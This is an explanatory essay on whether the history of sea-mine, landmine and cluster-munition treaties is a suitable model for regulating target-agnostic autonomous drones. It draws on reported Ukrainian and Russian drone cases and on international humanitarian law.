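# Are landmines the right precedent for regulating autonomous weapons?

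## Weapons that attack whatever enters an area

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, uses a similar definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. A land mine fits this definition because it explodes when enough weight presses on it, whoever is standing there. Some drones now work in a comparable way. A soldier sends them into an area, and they attack the people and vehicles they detect there. States have been writing rules for mines since 1907, when they agreed limits on mines at sea, and in 1997 a large majority of them banned anti-personnel land mines. Some of those who want a treaty on autonomous weapons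 take that history as a model, while others think it is the wrong one.

### The test near Bakhmut

The most detailed public account of such drones in use, by Matthew Sparkes in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, describes a single test in eastern Ukraine around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to an onboard mode nicknamed "Terminator", in which they searched a defined area and attacked what they found there. They had no link to anyone in that mode, so they sent back no video and no operator could veto a strike.

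Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) retells the interview and reports that drones with human pilots flew over the area afterwards and that the tally was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, by the aviation journalist Niles, gives the same count and adds that the company has not repeated the trial.

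Kokhanovskyy is the source for nearly all of this. He gave the number of drones, the mode and the lack of a link, and the death count is also his, since his own company sent the piloted drones to check. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test, according to Niles, and officials at the press event said that humans make the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the last stage of an interception.

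Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the matter too, since he wants that prohibition changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). He may gain from a reputation for having gone first. But he seems unlikely to have invented the story, because he has admitted to something his own government says it does not do.

Even a full official confirmation would lack facts that matter to lawyers, because nobody watched the strikes. The pilot of a drone that arrives later can find two bodies, but cannot tell whether the men were advancing, running away, already wounded or holding up their hands when they were hit.

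### A mine and a drone, step by step

A pressure mine and one of these quadcopters have very little in common as machines, but the same steps lie between the person who uses the weapon and the person it kills.

A person activates the weapon, after which it needs no further human action to strike. A soldier activates a mine by laying and arming it. The drones near Bakhmut were activated, at the latest, when they were switched to autonomous mode. At activation, the user knows what sort of weapon it is, where it lies or which area it will search, and what the last reconnaissance showed, but not who will enter the area.

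Then a sensor measures the surroundings. The mine's sensor measures only weight, while the drone has a camera and software that detects shapes in the picture. The user can know in advance what each sensor can register. A camera can register a uniform, which a pressure plate cannot, but it cannot register what the person wearing it intends. Because no signal comes back, the user does not know what the sensor is registering at any given moment.

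The weapon then strikes when its sensors detect a match with its target profile, which is a pattern such as a weight, a heat source, a shape or a radar signature. The mine's profile is a weight threshold. Kokhanovskyy described the drones' profile only as "everything", which cannot be literal, because a field at the front is full of trees, fence posts and rubble, and the drones would have attacked those too. The software must have distinguished people and vehicles from the background, much as the mine's threshold distinguishes a person from a hare. Neither profile distinguishes a soldier from a farmer. Such weapons are target-agnostic, meaning that they attack whatever they detect in their area without trying to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects. A user who knows the profile exactly may still not know how many people in the area fit it besides enemy soldiers.

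Last, the weapon applies force. The mine explodes where it lies, while the drone flies to its target. The user cannot intervene between the match and the strike in either case, and may not learn for some time that a strike has happened, as near Bakhmut, where finding out took a second flight.

Users of mines and users of autonomous weapons share this ignorance, and it is the core of the ICRC's concern. The ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. This concern does not depend on artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" for the same reason that it counts a drone with a neural network as an autonomous weapon. After activation, something in the environment triggers the force without a further human decision.

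In mine law, a mine is a victim-activated weapon, meaning that the person or object it harms sets it off, rather than an operator. The term fits the drone less obviously, since the target doesn't touch it, but it still applies in the sense that a person who walks into view of the camera takes the last human action before the strike. The fit is weakest at the matching step, where a pressure plate compares a single number and a drone's software could in principle use much more information.

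Two weapons that look similar fall outside the definition. One is a mine that a soldier watching the road detonates by command. The other is a drone that locks on to a target after an operator has picked it, which is by far the more common arrangement in Ukraine. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, until 2026 both armies had used machine vision at scale only in this final stretch of an attack.

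For years, armed forces have also used weapons that do meet the definition, without much public alarm. Ships and vehicles carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles on their own. The ICRC describes the usual conditions: the targets are missiles, radars or warships, civilians are absent or behind barriers, many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human supervisor can nearly always stop them. It singles out mines as the exception, which armies used far more loosely and with far worse results. A drone that finds and attacks people in a field after its link to the operator is cut meets few of those conditions, so it has more in common with a mine than with a warship's missile defence.

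### Unable to discriminate, set not to, or mistaken

People call all sorts of weapons indiscriminate, and the word hides differences that matter for any rule.

A pressure mine cannot discriminate between targets, and no setting would make it spare a child heavy enough to trigger it. Only people can limit whom it harms, by choosing where to lay it and by fencing and guarding the area.

A drone may carry software that can tell a tank from a tractor, but its user may leave that ability out of the mission. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by the newsletter writer craigssmith, describes Ukrainian systems that identify and classify Russian equipment in live video, with the help of a state dataset of more than two million hours of drone footage. Whether the quadcopters of 2024 carried such software is not public. If they did, their failure to discriminate was a human choice that could have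 been reversed before take-off. If they did not, they were much closer to flying mines. The two would look alike from the outside, and the same airframe could be used either way on different missions. This is a problem for a ban on a type of device, because a drone may be target-agnostic only because of its mission settings.

A weapon designed to be selective can still kill the wrong people. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and experts concluded from the wreckage that operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, but that it selected its own target for the last stretch, using software reportedly trained to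 recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded short of the tanks. The evidence for autonomy is better here than for the test near Bakhmut, though it also comes from one side in the war. Meduza lists the lack of any antenna for an operator's signal, the absence of transmissions from a group of about six drones, and unencrypted code that showed which kinds of object the software was meant to find. The reporters saw two other wrecks, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people.

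According to the published account, the drone hit a building on the way, and nothing suggests that its software mistook the three people for propane tanks. Better recognition would therefore not have saved anyone that day. A weapon's steering, fuse or aim can fail as well as its recognition.

A second problem with treating Zaporizhzhia as a lawful attack that went astray is that a propane tank at a city petrol station is on its face a civilian object. Even if the drone had flown perfectly and struck exactly what its developers had trained it to strike, the attack might still have been unlawful. A weapon that sorts targets finely can still be used unlawfully, because lawfulness depends on what people have told it to sort for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", a description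 that would also fit a minelayer.

### One obstacle fewer

Although the hardware for autonomous attack is cheap and already at the front, human pilots still fly most attack drones. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that this is largely because software is bad at telling enemy from friend on a battlefield, so the task still takes a human. Soldiers hide, use camouflage and set out decoys, and the drone's own side is often close by.

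If drones need a human operator because someone has to tell targets apart, then a commander who is willing to attack without distinguishing between targets can do without the operator. Drones that attack whatever enters an area can therefore be fielded sooner than drones that select their targets, because they don't need the ability to distinguish targets, which protects civilians.

Craigssmith reaches the same conclusion from geography. In this view, the hardest technical problem is telling a soldier from a medic, or an army lorry from a civilian one, and that problem is easier to leave unsolved along an emptied strip of front line. The more a commander can assume that anyone who moves there is hostile, the easier it is to let a machine pick the targets. Moving from the drones that Ukraine already flies to drones like Kokhanovskyy's would then mostly require a decision about doctrine and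 little new engineering.

The argument is strong, but even a commander who does not care which enemy soldier dies cares about his own, and a target-agnostic drone will attack them as readily as anyone else. The area therefore has to be free of friendly troops as well as civilians, as it does with minefields. Choussat accepts that discrimination is useful in battle, ethics aside, and that most countries have little reason to build weapons without it. One academic who spoke to New Scientist went further and concluded that the 2024 test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That infers a lot from the silence after the test. It is unclear whether ten drones for two soldiers and a truck was a good result, because nobody has published how many people and vehicles were there to find.

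Selective weapons may also be getting easier to develop. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and a former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. If software becomes good at telling targets apart, target-agnostic drones will lose some of the advantage of being easier to develop. Militaries would still be tempted to use them where the ground seems empty.

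### The rules that already apply

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war, called international humanitarian law, covers them as it covers any weapon. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and most of the rules below also bind states as customary law. A machine has no legal duties, so the commander who plans or launches the attack must comply with all the rules.

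Under the basic rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature and almost always meets this test, but a civilian lorry meets it only at certain times, such as when it is carrying troops. People's status can change too, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that they are.

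When a target is lawful but civilians are nearby, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this judgement from the information available before the attack. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the strike will happen, and the user of a mine or an autonomous drone does not know the exact place or time.

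Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Feasible means practically possible at the time. The ICRC holds that a user cannot plead the limits of an autonomous weapon if another available weapon or method would have allowed the precaution. On this view, a defender of the Bakhmut test could not say that the duty to call off the attack did not arise because the drone's link was cut, if the user had an alternative that could have been called off.

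Finally, the law protects soldiers who are hors de combat, or out of the fight, because of wounds, sickness, capture or surrender. This protection can begin within seconds, and whether it applies depends on context. The ICRC contrasts a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender with one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements could look much the same to a sensor.

This last rule may be the hardest for a drone to meet at a front line emptied of civilians. If no civilians were left in the area near Bakhmut, there was little civilian harm to weigh under the proportionality rule, and anyone the drones found was probably a soldier. But the first strike can leave wounded soldiers, who are also protected, for the next drone to find. The ICRC warns that swarms that cannot recognise surrender or injury could, in some circumstances, break the rule against fighting on the basis that there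 shall be no survivors.

The distinction between indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks also recurs throughout the debate about mines. An indiscriminate weapon is one that by its nature cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. Weapons are judged by their normal or expected uses, and an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful everywhere. An indiscriminate attack is a particular use of a weapon, which may itself be lawful, that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a crowd makes an indiscriminate attack, even though a rifle is not an indiscriminate weapon.

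The ICRC gives two examples of indiscriminate attacks that are close to the drone's case. One is activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The other is activating one without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could set it off. By that standard, the lawfulness of the Bakhmut test depends heavily on what the people who launched the drone knew about the area, and they have not said. An indiscriminate attack would not by itself make the quadcopter an indiscriminate weapon. The fault lay in the attack if the software could have discriminated and somebody set it not to, but the objection is to the weapon itself if the software could never do so. The long argument over mines began with that second kind of objection.

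### The question and four answers

Is the law that states wrote for mines the right model for target-agnostic drones, and for autonomous weapons in general?

One answer is to ban weapons that target people, as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty banned anti-personnel mines, because no user can know at activation whether the person who triggers the strike will be a lawful target. A milder answer is to allow them within limits on place, time and type of target, as a 1996 protocol does for mines the ban doesn't cover. Critics reject the comparison because, unlike a pressure plate, a machine with a camera and good software can learn to tell a soldier from a child. Mine law may also not go far enough for some weapons, since a mine responds to the same weight in the same way each time, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can fully predict how adaptive systems behave.

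## How mine law dealt with weapons that cannot tell who sets them off

Between 1907 and 2008 states agreed on five instruments that deal with mines and cluster munitions. Mines in 1907 could not recognise their targets, and for most of the following century negotiators set rules for the people using mines rather than requiring mines that could. These rules covered where soldiers could lay mines, how long the mines could stay dangerous, and who had to monitor, record and remove them. In 1997 most states abandoned that approach for anti-personnel mines and banned them. In 2008, for the first time, negotiators exempted a weapon partly because of what its sensors could do.

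### Mines at sea

A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whether a warship's or a ferry's. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) declared in its preamble that it was "impossible to forbid" such mines at the time, so it restricted them instead, until better rules became possible.

The convention has three core prohibitions. A state may not lay unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It may not lay anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose, or use torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

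Each prohibition applies once nobody can know where the mine is or what it will meet, but none makes a mine better at telling ships apart. An anchored mine stays where it was laid, so its owner can warn ships to keep away, but the warning is worthless once the cable breaks. The one-hour limit for drifting mines also limits how far they can travel while live. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts about two nautical miles before it becomes harmless, whereas one that stayed live for a week could drift more than three hundred.

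The drones near Bakhmut, by contrast, began to select targets once they had no link to an operator, which is roughly when the 1907 rule's one-hour limit for disarming a weapon begins. A quadcopter's battery might well run out within that hour, but a crashed drone with a live warhead would still not be harmless.

The rest of Hague Convention VIII deals with the danger to ships from minefields that are still in place. Belligerents must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones to ship owners and governments as soon as military needs permit. A neutral state that mines its own coast must give notice in advance. After the war, each state removes its own mines and tells its former enemy where it laid mines off that enemy's coast. The land mine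 treaties also include rules on watching, warning about, recording and clearing mines.

The convention also has gaps that a navy could exploit. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a commander who has any other purpose as well may lay them. States whose mines did not yet meet the technical standards promised only to convert them "as soon as possible". The convention applies only if every belligerent is a party, so one outsider joining a war releases everyone else. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced customary law. The negotiators also defined the weapon by the trigger they knew. The same article points out that the convention covers only automatic contact mines, which effectively leaves out modern influence mines that respond to a ship's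 magnetism, noise or pressure without being touched.

### Rules for the soldier who lays the mine

Land mines got their own rules in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980) defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". This definition is much broader than the one for contact mines at sea, because it covers mines triggered by magnetic sensors or tripwires as well as pressure plates.

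The protocol prohibits indiscriminate use, which it defines as a kind of placement. Placing a mine is indiscriminate if the mine is not on, or directed against, a military objective, if the method of delivery cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or if the expected harm to civilians breaks the rule of proportionality.

These rules are close to the ordinary rules on attacks, but the negotiators tied them to the moment a mine is laid, because nobody makes a decision about it after that. A soldier who mines a track used by troops at night and by farmers in the morning has to weigh in advance the possible harm to everyone who may walk along it while the mine lasts, which is hardly possible if the mine lasts thirty years. Many of the rules states added later can be read as attempts to make that forecast manageable, by shortening the period it has to cover or by keeping civilians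 out of the mined area.

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), or Amended Protocol II, keeps the original protocol's definition of indiscriminate use and adds that a soldier who doubts whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use must presume that it is not. It also extends the rules to civil wars.

The 1980 protocol allowed armies to scatter mines by artillery or aircraft within any area that was a military objective or that "contains military objectives", so a single barracks could qualify a whole district. Amended Protocol II drops that phrase. It also forbids treating several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. If a town has a barracks at one end and a fuel depot at the other, a commander may mine the approaches to each but may not scatter mines over the streets between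 them as if the town were one large target.

The 1980 protocol also restricted hand-laid mines in populated places where no ground fighting was under way or imminent. Armies could lay them there only on or close to an enemy military objective, or with measures such as sentries, warnings or fences to protect civilians. Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, keeps that rule for booby-traps and similar devices, but not for mines. Anyone who lays mines anywhere must still take all feasible precautions. The amended protocol lists what to consider: the short- and long-term effect on local civilians for the life of the minefield, possible protective measures, whether alternatives are available, and how long the army needs the mines. Users must also give effective advance warning of any mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The 1980 protocol required this warning only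 for mines delivered from a distance.

Amended Protocol II requires armies that lay anti-personnel mines by hand to limit the danger either in time or in place. They can use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves on a fixed schedule. Or they can use mines that last indefinitely, provided that they mark the perimeter of the mined area, fence it or protect it by other means, have military personnel monitor it so that civilians are effectively kept out, and clear the mines before abandoning it.

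The protocol makes a narrow exception for mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. For up to 72 hours, soldiers may keep civilians out by watching the area instead of marking and fencing its perimeter, if the mines are in the immediate proximity of the unit that laid them.

Fencing, monitoring and clearance are least reliable when a front is moving. The protocol releases an army from these duties if enemy action forces it out of the area or makes compliance impossible. The force that takes over the ground must then maintain the protections, but only "to the maximum extent feasible", and it may not know where the mines are.

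In 1980 states promised to record all the minefields they had planned in advance, but only to "endeavour" to record the rest. Since 1996 they have had to record every minefield, fixing its location by at least two reference points and listing the types and numbers of mines and the date and time of laying. They must also make each anti-personnel mine detectable, with a signal equal to that of at least eight grams of iron. Mines must be cleared without delay once active hostilities end. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, gives this responsibility to whichever government controls the territory, which may not be the side that laid them. An army that has lost the ground must give the new holder technical and material assistance, as far as the new holder permits.

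### A thousand scattered mines

Armies cannot fence off mines that an aircraft has just scattered behind enemy lines. For these mines, the 1980 protocol let armies choose between recording the location accurately and fitting each mine with a mechanism that would make it harmless when it no longer served its purpose. In 1996 states required both for anti-personnel mines scattered this way and set numerical standards for the mechanism.

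If an army scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them become active, Amended Protocol II requires at least 90 per cent, or 900, to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. After 120 days, at most one of the 1,000 may still function as a mine.

If all 100 permitted failures occur, the back-up has to disable 99 of them:

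1,000 mines × 10% that fail to self-destruct × 1% that fail to deactivate = 1 working mine.

The limit applies to the two mechanisms combined, so a manufacturer can partly make up for a weakness in one with greater reliability in the other. If only 10 mines in 1,000 failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in one of those ten and the design would still pass. A design would not pass if more than 10 per cent of its mines failed to self-destruct, even if the back-up always worked.

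This rule is much more exact than "as soon as possible", but it is a standard for how the mines are "designed and constructed", and an army that scattered 100,000 of them could meet it and still leave 100 working mines after four months. Up to 99 of every thousand mines may also be lying in the field deactivated but with their explosive inside, and a farmer or deminer who finds one has no easy way of knowing whether it still works.

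The rule also does nothing for people who enter the field in the first month, when all 1,000 mines may be live. It shortens the period that the user has to forecast, but the mines still cannot tell who sets them off. States that could not comply at once could defer the requirement for up to nine years for mines they already had. For scattered mines other than anti-personnel ones, the protocol sets no figures and requires self-destruction or neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible".

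### A ban defined by the trigger

The Mine Ban Treaty followed in 1997. Its parties undertake never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Because the ban is so broad, its scope depends almost entirely on how the treaty defines an anti-personnel mine. The definition covers any mine that will disable, injure or kill people and whose design makes it explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

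Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine almost as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does, but it covers only mines "primarily" designed to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The 1997 treaty omits "primarily". Under the Protocol's wording, a government could argue that a mine with two uses was primarily for something else.

The Mine Ban Treaty's definition does not depend on who laid the mine, where, for how long or with what precautions. A fenced and guarded mine with a perfect safety record and a working self-destruction mechanism is just as illegal as one on a path to a school. The treaty cites the principle of distinction, but nobody has to show that a given minefield violated it, because examining the mine is enough. For a court or an inspector, this is far easier than reconstructing what an officer expected when laying a minefield.

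Command-detonated mines fall outside the ban because of the same few words. If a soldier watches a path and presses a switch when an enemy patrol comes by, the patrol's presence is the soldier's reason for acting, but the soldier causes the explosion. The ICRC's guide to the treaty for non-specialists contrasts weapons that somebody must aim and fire with mines that the victim sets off. The soldier decides whether to attack the people on the path, a judgement that a pressure plate cannot make. If the soldier judges badly or criminally, the ordinary law on attacks applies, as it does to someone with a rifle.

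Some munitions can be set off either by a soldier's switch or by a tripwire. One built for command detonation was arguably not "designed" for the tripwire. Canada closed this gap in its implementing statute, which covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Under that wording, what the user has done to the weapon counts as well as what the manufacturer built. Anyone drafting a ban on target-agnostic drones would also have to decide whether to count what the user does, since these drones may differ from selective ones only in their mission settings.

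The negotiators also left out anti-vehicle mines. The demining organisation FSD explains that these typically need greater pressure to detonate and so fall outside the ban, as do naval mines. In the terms used for drones, the Mine Ban Treaty sorts mines by target profile, banning those designed to be set off by a person but not those designed to be set off by a vehicle. The exemption cannot rest on an ability to distinguish military from civilian targets, because anti-vehicle mines have none. A loaded bus may weigh enough to set off a mine meant for an army lorry. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal under the general law and, for its parties, Amended Protocol II.

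Anti-handling devices, which are attachments that explode when somebody tries to move or disarm a mine, made the line harder to draw. A person's touch can set off an anti-vehicle mine fitted with one, which would seem to bring it within the ban, so the negotiators added a sentence saying that the device alone does not make such a mine an anti-personnel mine. They defined the device as one that activates when somebody tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

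On a natural reading of "intentionally", a fuse so sensitive that it sets off the mine when a farmer stumbles against it is not an anti-handling device, so the exemption does not protect a mine with such a fuse. According to Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has pressed states about what the definitions mean for these mines since the negotiations ended. Even under this strict reading, tampering counts as a sign that a person is a fair target, although humanitarian deminers tamper with mines deliberately and curious children may too.

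The Mine Ban Treaty gives parties four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined areas. Until they finish clearing, they must use the older methods of marking, monitoring and fencing those areas, to at least the standard of the 1996 protocol.

### A sensor as a ground for exemption

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and releases smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. A single attack may involve hundreds or many thousands of them, according to the United Nations' background note *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Submunitions harm civilians both when they land, because they hit whatever is in the area, and afterward, because those that fail to explode lie there until somebody disturbs them. An unexploded submunition then works much like a mine, although nobody designed it as one.

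The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans these weapons and excludes mines from its scope, since other treaties cover them. To avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from duds, the negotiators left out of the definition only those munitions that meet five conditions together:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
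- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The two electronic requirements continue the 1996 approach, without its percentages. The requirement to detect and engage a single target object is new. In earlier instruments in this line, a weapon's ability to find its own target was never a reason to permit it.

The weapons the negotiators had in mind have sensor-fuzed submunitions. An artillery shell opens above the target area and releases two of them, which scan the ground as they fall. If a submunition's sensors detect something that matches the target profile of an armoured vehicle, it fires at it. Otherwise, it destroys itself. These are autonomous weapon systems by the definition used here, because the gunner chooses the area and the submunition selects the vehicle. They differ from mines mainly in how briefly they operate.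 Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, gives a search area of 32,000 square metres for the Franco-Swedish 155 BONUS, about four and a half football pitches, and says that its submunition covers this in less than four seconds. The gunner's information about the area at the moment of firing is still nearly up to date when the weapon strikes.

Jenzen-Jones, an arms and munitions specialist, applied the convention's definition to five such weapons. All five have submunitions that are each designed to detect and engage a single target object. The weapons differ mainly in how many submunitions they carry and how much each one weighs.

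| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | No |
| 155 BONUS (France and Sweden) | 2 | 6.5 kg | No |
| M898 SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | No |
| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes |

A weapon therefore needs the sensor to be exempt, but the sensor alone is not enough. Jenzen-Jones notes that a bomb carrying ten or more BONUS submunitions would be illegal for parties to the convention, while an existing rocket that carries five of the Russian submunitions would not.

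The convention also requires a submunition to engage a single target object without requiring that object to be military. The old objection to cluster munitions was that they hit everything within an area. A weapon that picks out one vehicle and fires only at that answers the objection, even if the vehicle is civilian. Under the ordinary rules, the gunner must still judge whether the target is lawful, and Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles. Newer ones compare the object's height, width and heat with a stored profile, which presumably rules out a house or a small car more easily than a large civilian lorry with a warm engine.

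### How these weapons performed

The best figures for an exempted type come from Iraq in 2003. American artillery fired 108 SADARM shells and destroyed 48 vehicles, according to two officers of the division that used them, cited by Jenzen-Jones. Each shell carried two submunitions, so the 216 submunitions destroyed a little over one vehicle for every five fired. The officers reported that commanders came to request SADARM instead of massed artillery against stationary vehicles, which would have meant far more explosive landing on the same ground. The figures do not show what happened to the other 168 submunitions, or whether all 48 vehicles were military. At least one submunition was photographed unexploded in Iraq. The US Army had already stopped buying the shell in 2000, largely because of its cost and unreliability.

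There is very little evidence about how the two European shells perform in combat. Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that nobody had used them in combat, but that is no longer true. Mezha's *SMArt 155 or 155 BONUS?* (2022) describes a strike on a tank in Ukraine that observers attributed to one of the two shells, though they disagreed about which. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* also documents the German shell there. The manufacturer's page, KNDS's *155mm Bonus*, advertises a hit probability "combat proven" by the French Army. This evidence cannot establish how often the shells fail or hit the wrong vehicle.

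There is more evidence on the CBU-105. The convention bans this weapon, but it is still relevant to the exemption because, by Jenzen-Jones's assessment, it meets the three requirements on sensing, self-destruction and self-deactivation and fails only those on number and weight. Textron, the manufacturer, published remarks by an American air controller who called in 16 of the weapons near Kirkuk in 2003. He praised the results and credited the weapon with a "zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones writes that evidence from real use clearly contradicts that figure.

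Much of that evidence comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105 in at least six airstrikes in 2015 and 2016. Human Rights Watch (2016) found that in at least three of the attacks, submunitions had failed to separate from their canisters or had separated but not exploded. One attack injured a woman and two children in their homes in the port of Hodaida, and another wounded at least two civilians near a village in Saada governorate. A Textron spokesman had said that the submunitions were made to target armoured vehicles and were "not intended to target human beings at all." Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles at the site of any strike it documented.

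The organisation campaigns for the ban, and it investigated sites where something had gone wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its work. But one of its cases is hard to reconcile with the claimed reliability of better than 99 per cent. After a strike near a cement factory in Amran governorate, workers photographed three canisters with eight submunitions still attached. A CBU-105 releases 40. At a 1 per cent failure rate, 20 of these weapons would leave eight duds on average, and the factory staff found the casing of one. More may have fallen unseen, but 20 seems unlikely.

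Part of the discrepancy may come from how people count failures. The American export rule allowed no more than 1 per cent unexploded ordnance "after arming", and Jenzen-Jones says these submunitions cannot arm while still attached to the canister. A canister that crashes intact might therefore not count against the 1 per cent. It might also be less dangerous than an old-fashioned dud, though it still leaves explosives on the road to a quarry. Bomb disposal specialists told Jenzen-Jones that unexploded submunitions from this weapon were orders of magnitude safer than other types.

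The Yemen record gives reason to doubt a manufacturer's reliability figures and the assumption that a weapon built to find tanks will be used where there are tanks. It does not show how well the sensors work when a tank is present.

### The argument over the exemption

Many delegations at the Dublin negotiations on the convention opposed the exemption. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records their objections on 26 May, four days before the convention was adopted. Costa Rica and Mexico were among those that had proposed deleting the exemption. Venezuela complained that there was no evidence that meeting all the criteria would stop a munition from being indiscriminate. Jamaica feared a loophole for more advanced cluster munitions and doubted that any of them caused "acceptable" harm. Austria objected to setting abstract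 criteria without knowing the effects of future weapons, and wanted a test based on effects and a duty to report on new weapons. Spain thought the text favoured one technology over others and that the limit on the number of submunitions was arbitrary.

Defenders of the exemption based their case on the purpose of the ban. Germany said the aim was to ban munitions for area targets and allow those for point targets. Canada argued that not every existing or possible cluster munition was inherently indiscriminate, and Australia warned that too wide a ban might lead armies to develop other weapons that harmed civilians more. According to the Dublin record, the ICRC also distinguished submunitions from land mines. It thought the problem with submunitions was their characteristics, not their inherent nature, whereas the harm done by anti-personnel mines had justified a blanket ban. It insisted that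 a munition should have to meet every criterion, and it supported Norway's proposal to add a minimum weight to help prevent states from getting around the limit on numbers.

Venezuela's objection still looks sound. States accepted the sensing criterion because of what the weapons were designed to do, with little evidence from the field, and there is still little today. The wording does not require a submunition to have been tested against buses or tractors.

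The complaint about arbitrary numbers is weaker, because a cap on submunitions limits how much damage a bad sensor can do. If the target profile is wrong, a shell with two submunitions can attack two wrong vehicles, and a bomb with 40 can attack 40. The cutoff of ten is certainly arbitrary, and critics whom Jenzen-Jones quotes say that neither number nor weight can be shown to reduce area effects or the danger from duds. Jenzen-Jones also points out that an army could fire more shells to make up for the cap, but it would then have to make a new decision for each shell, or at least for each salvo.

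### Five techniques

States used five techniques in these instruments: they limited how long the weapon could stay dangerous, limited where it could be used, required it to become harmless when its users lost control of it, required a better sensor, or banned the trigger.

Some of these techniques are built into the weapon, while others depend on soldiers and officers. A built-in time limit still takes effect after the army that laid the mine has been routed, and a sea mine can have a mechanism that disarms it when its cable breaks. Limits on where mines are used depend on soldiers staying to guard a fence and on officers' maps surviving the war. Anyone who takes a mine apart can check its trigger, but no outsider can tell from the hardware whether a commander obeyed the rule against treating a town as one target.

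They also address different gaps in what the user knows. A minelayer who knows that a mine will stop working within 30 days still cannot say who will step on it, but has far fewer days to worry about. Fences reduce the number of civilians who might come near. The ban on anti-personnel mines instead rests on the premise that the user cannot know which person will set off the weapon.

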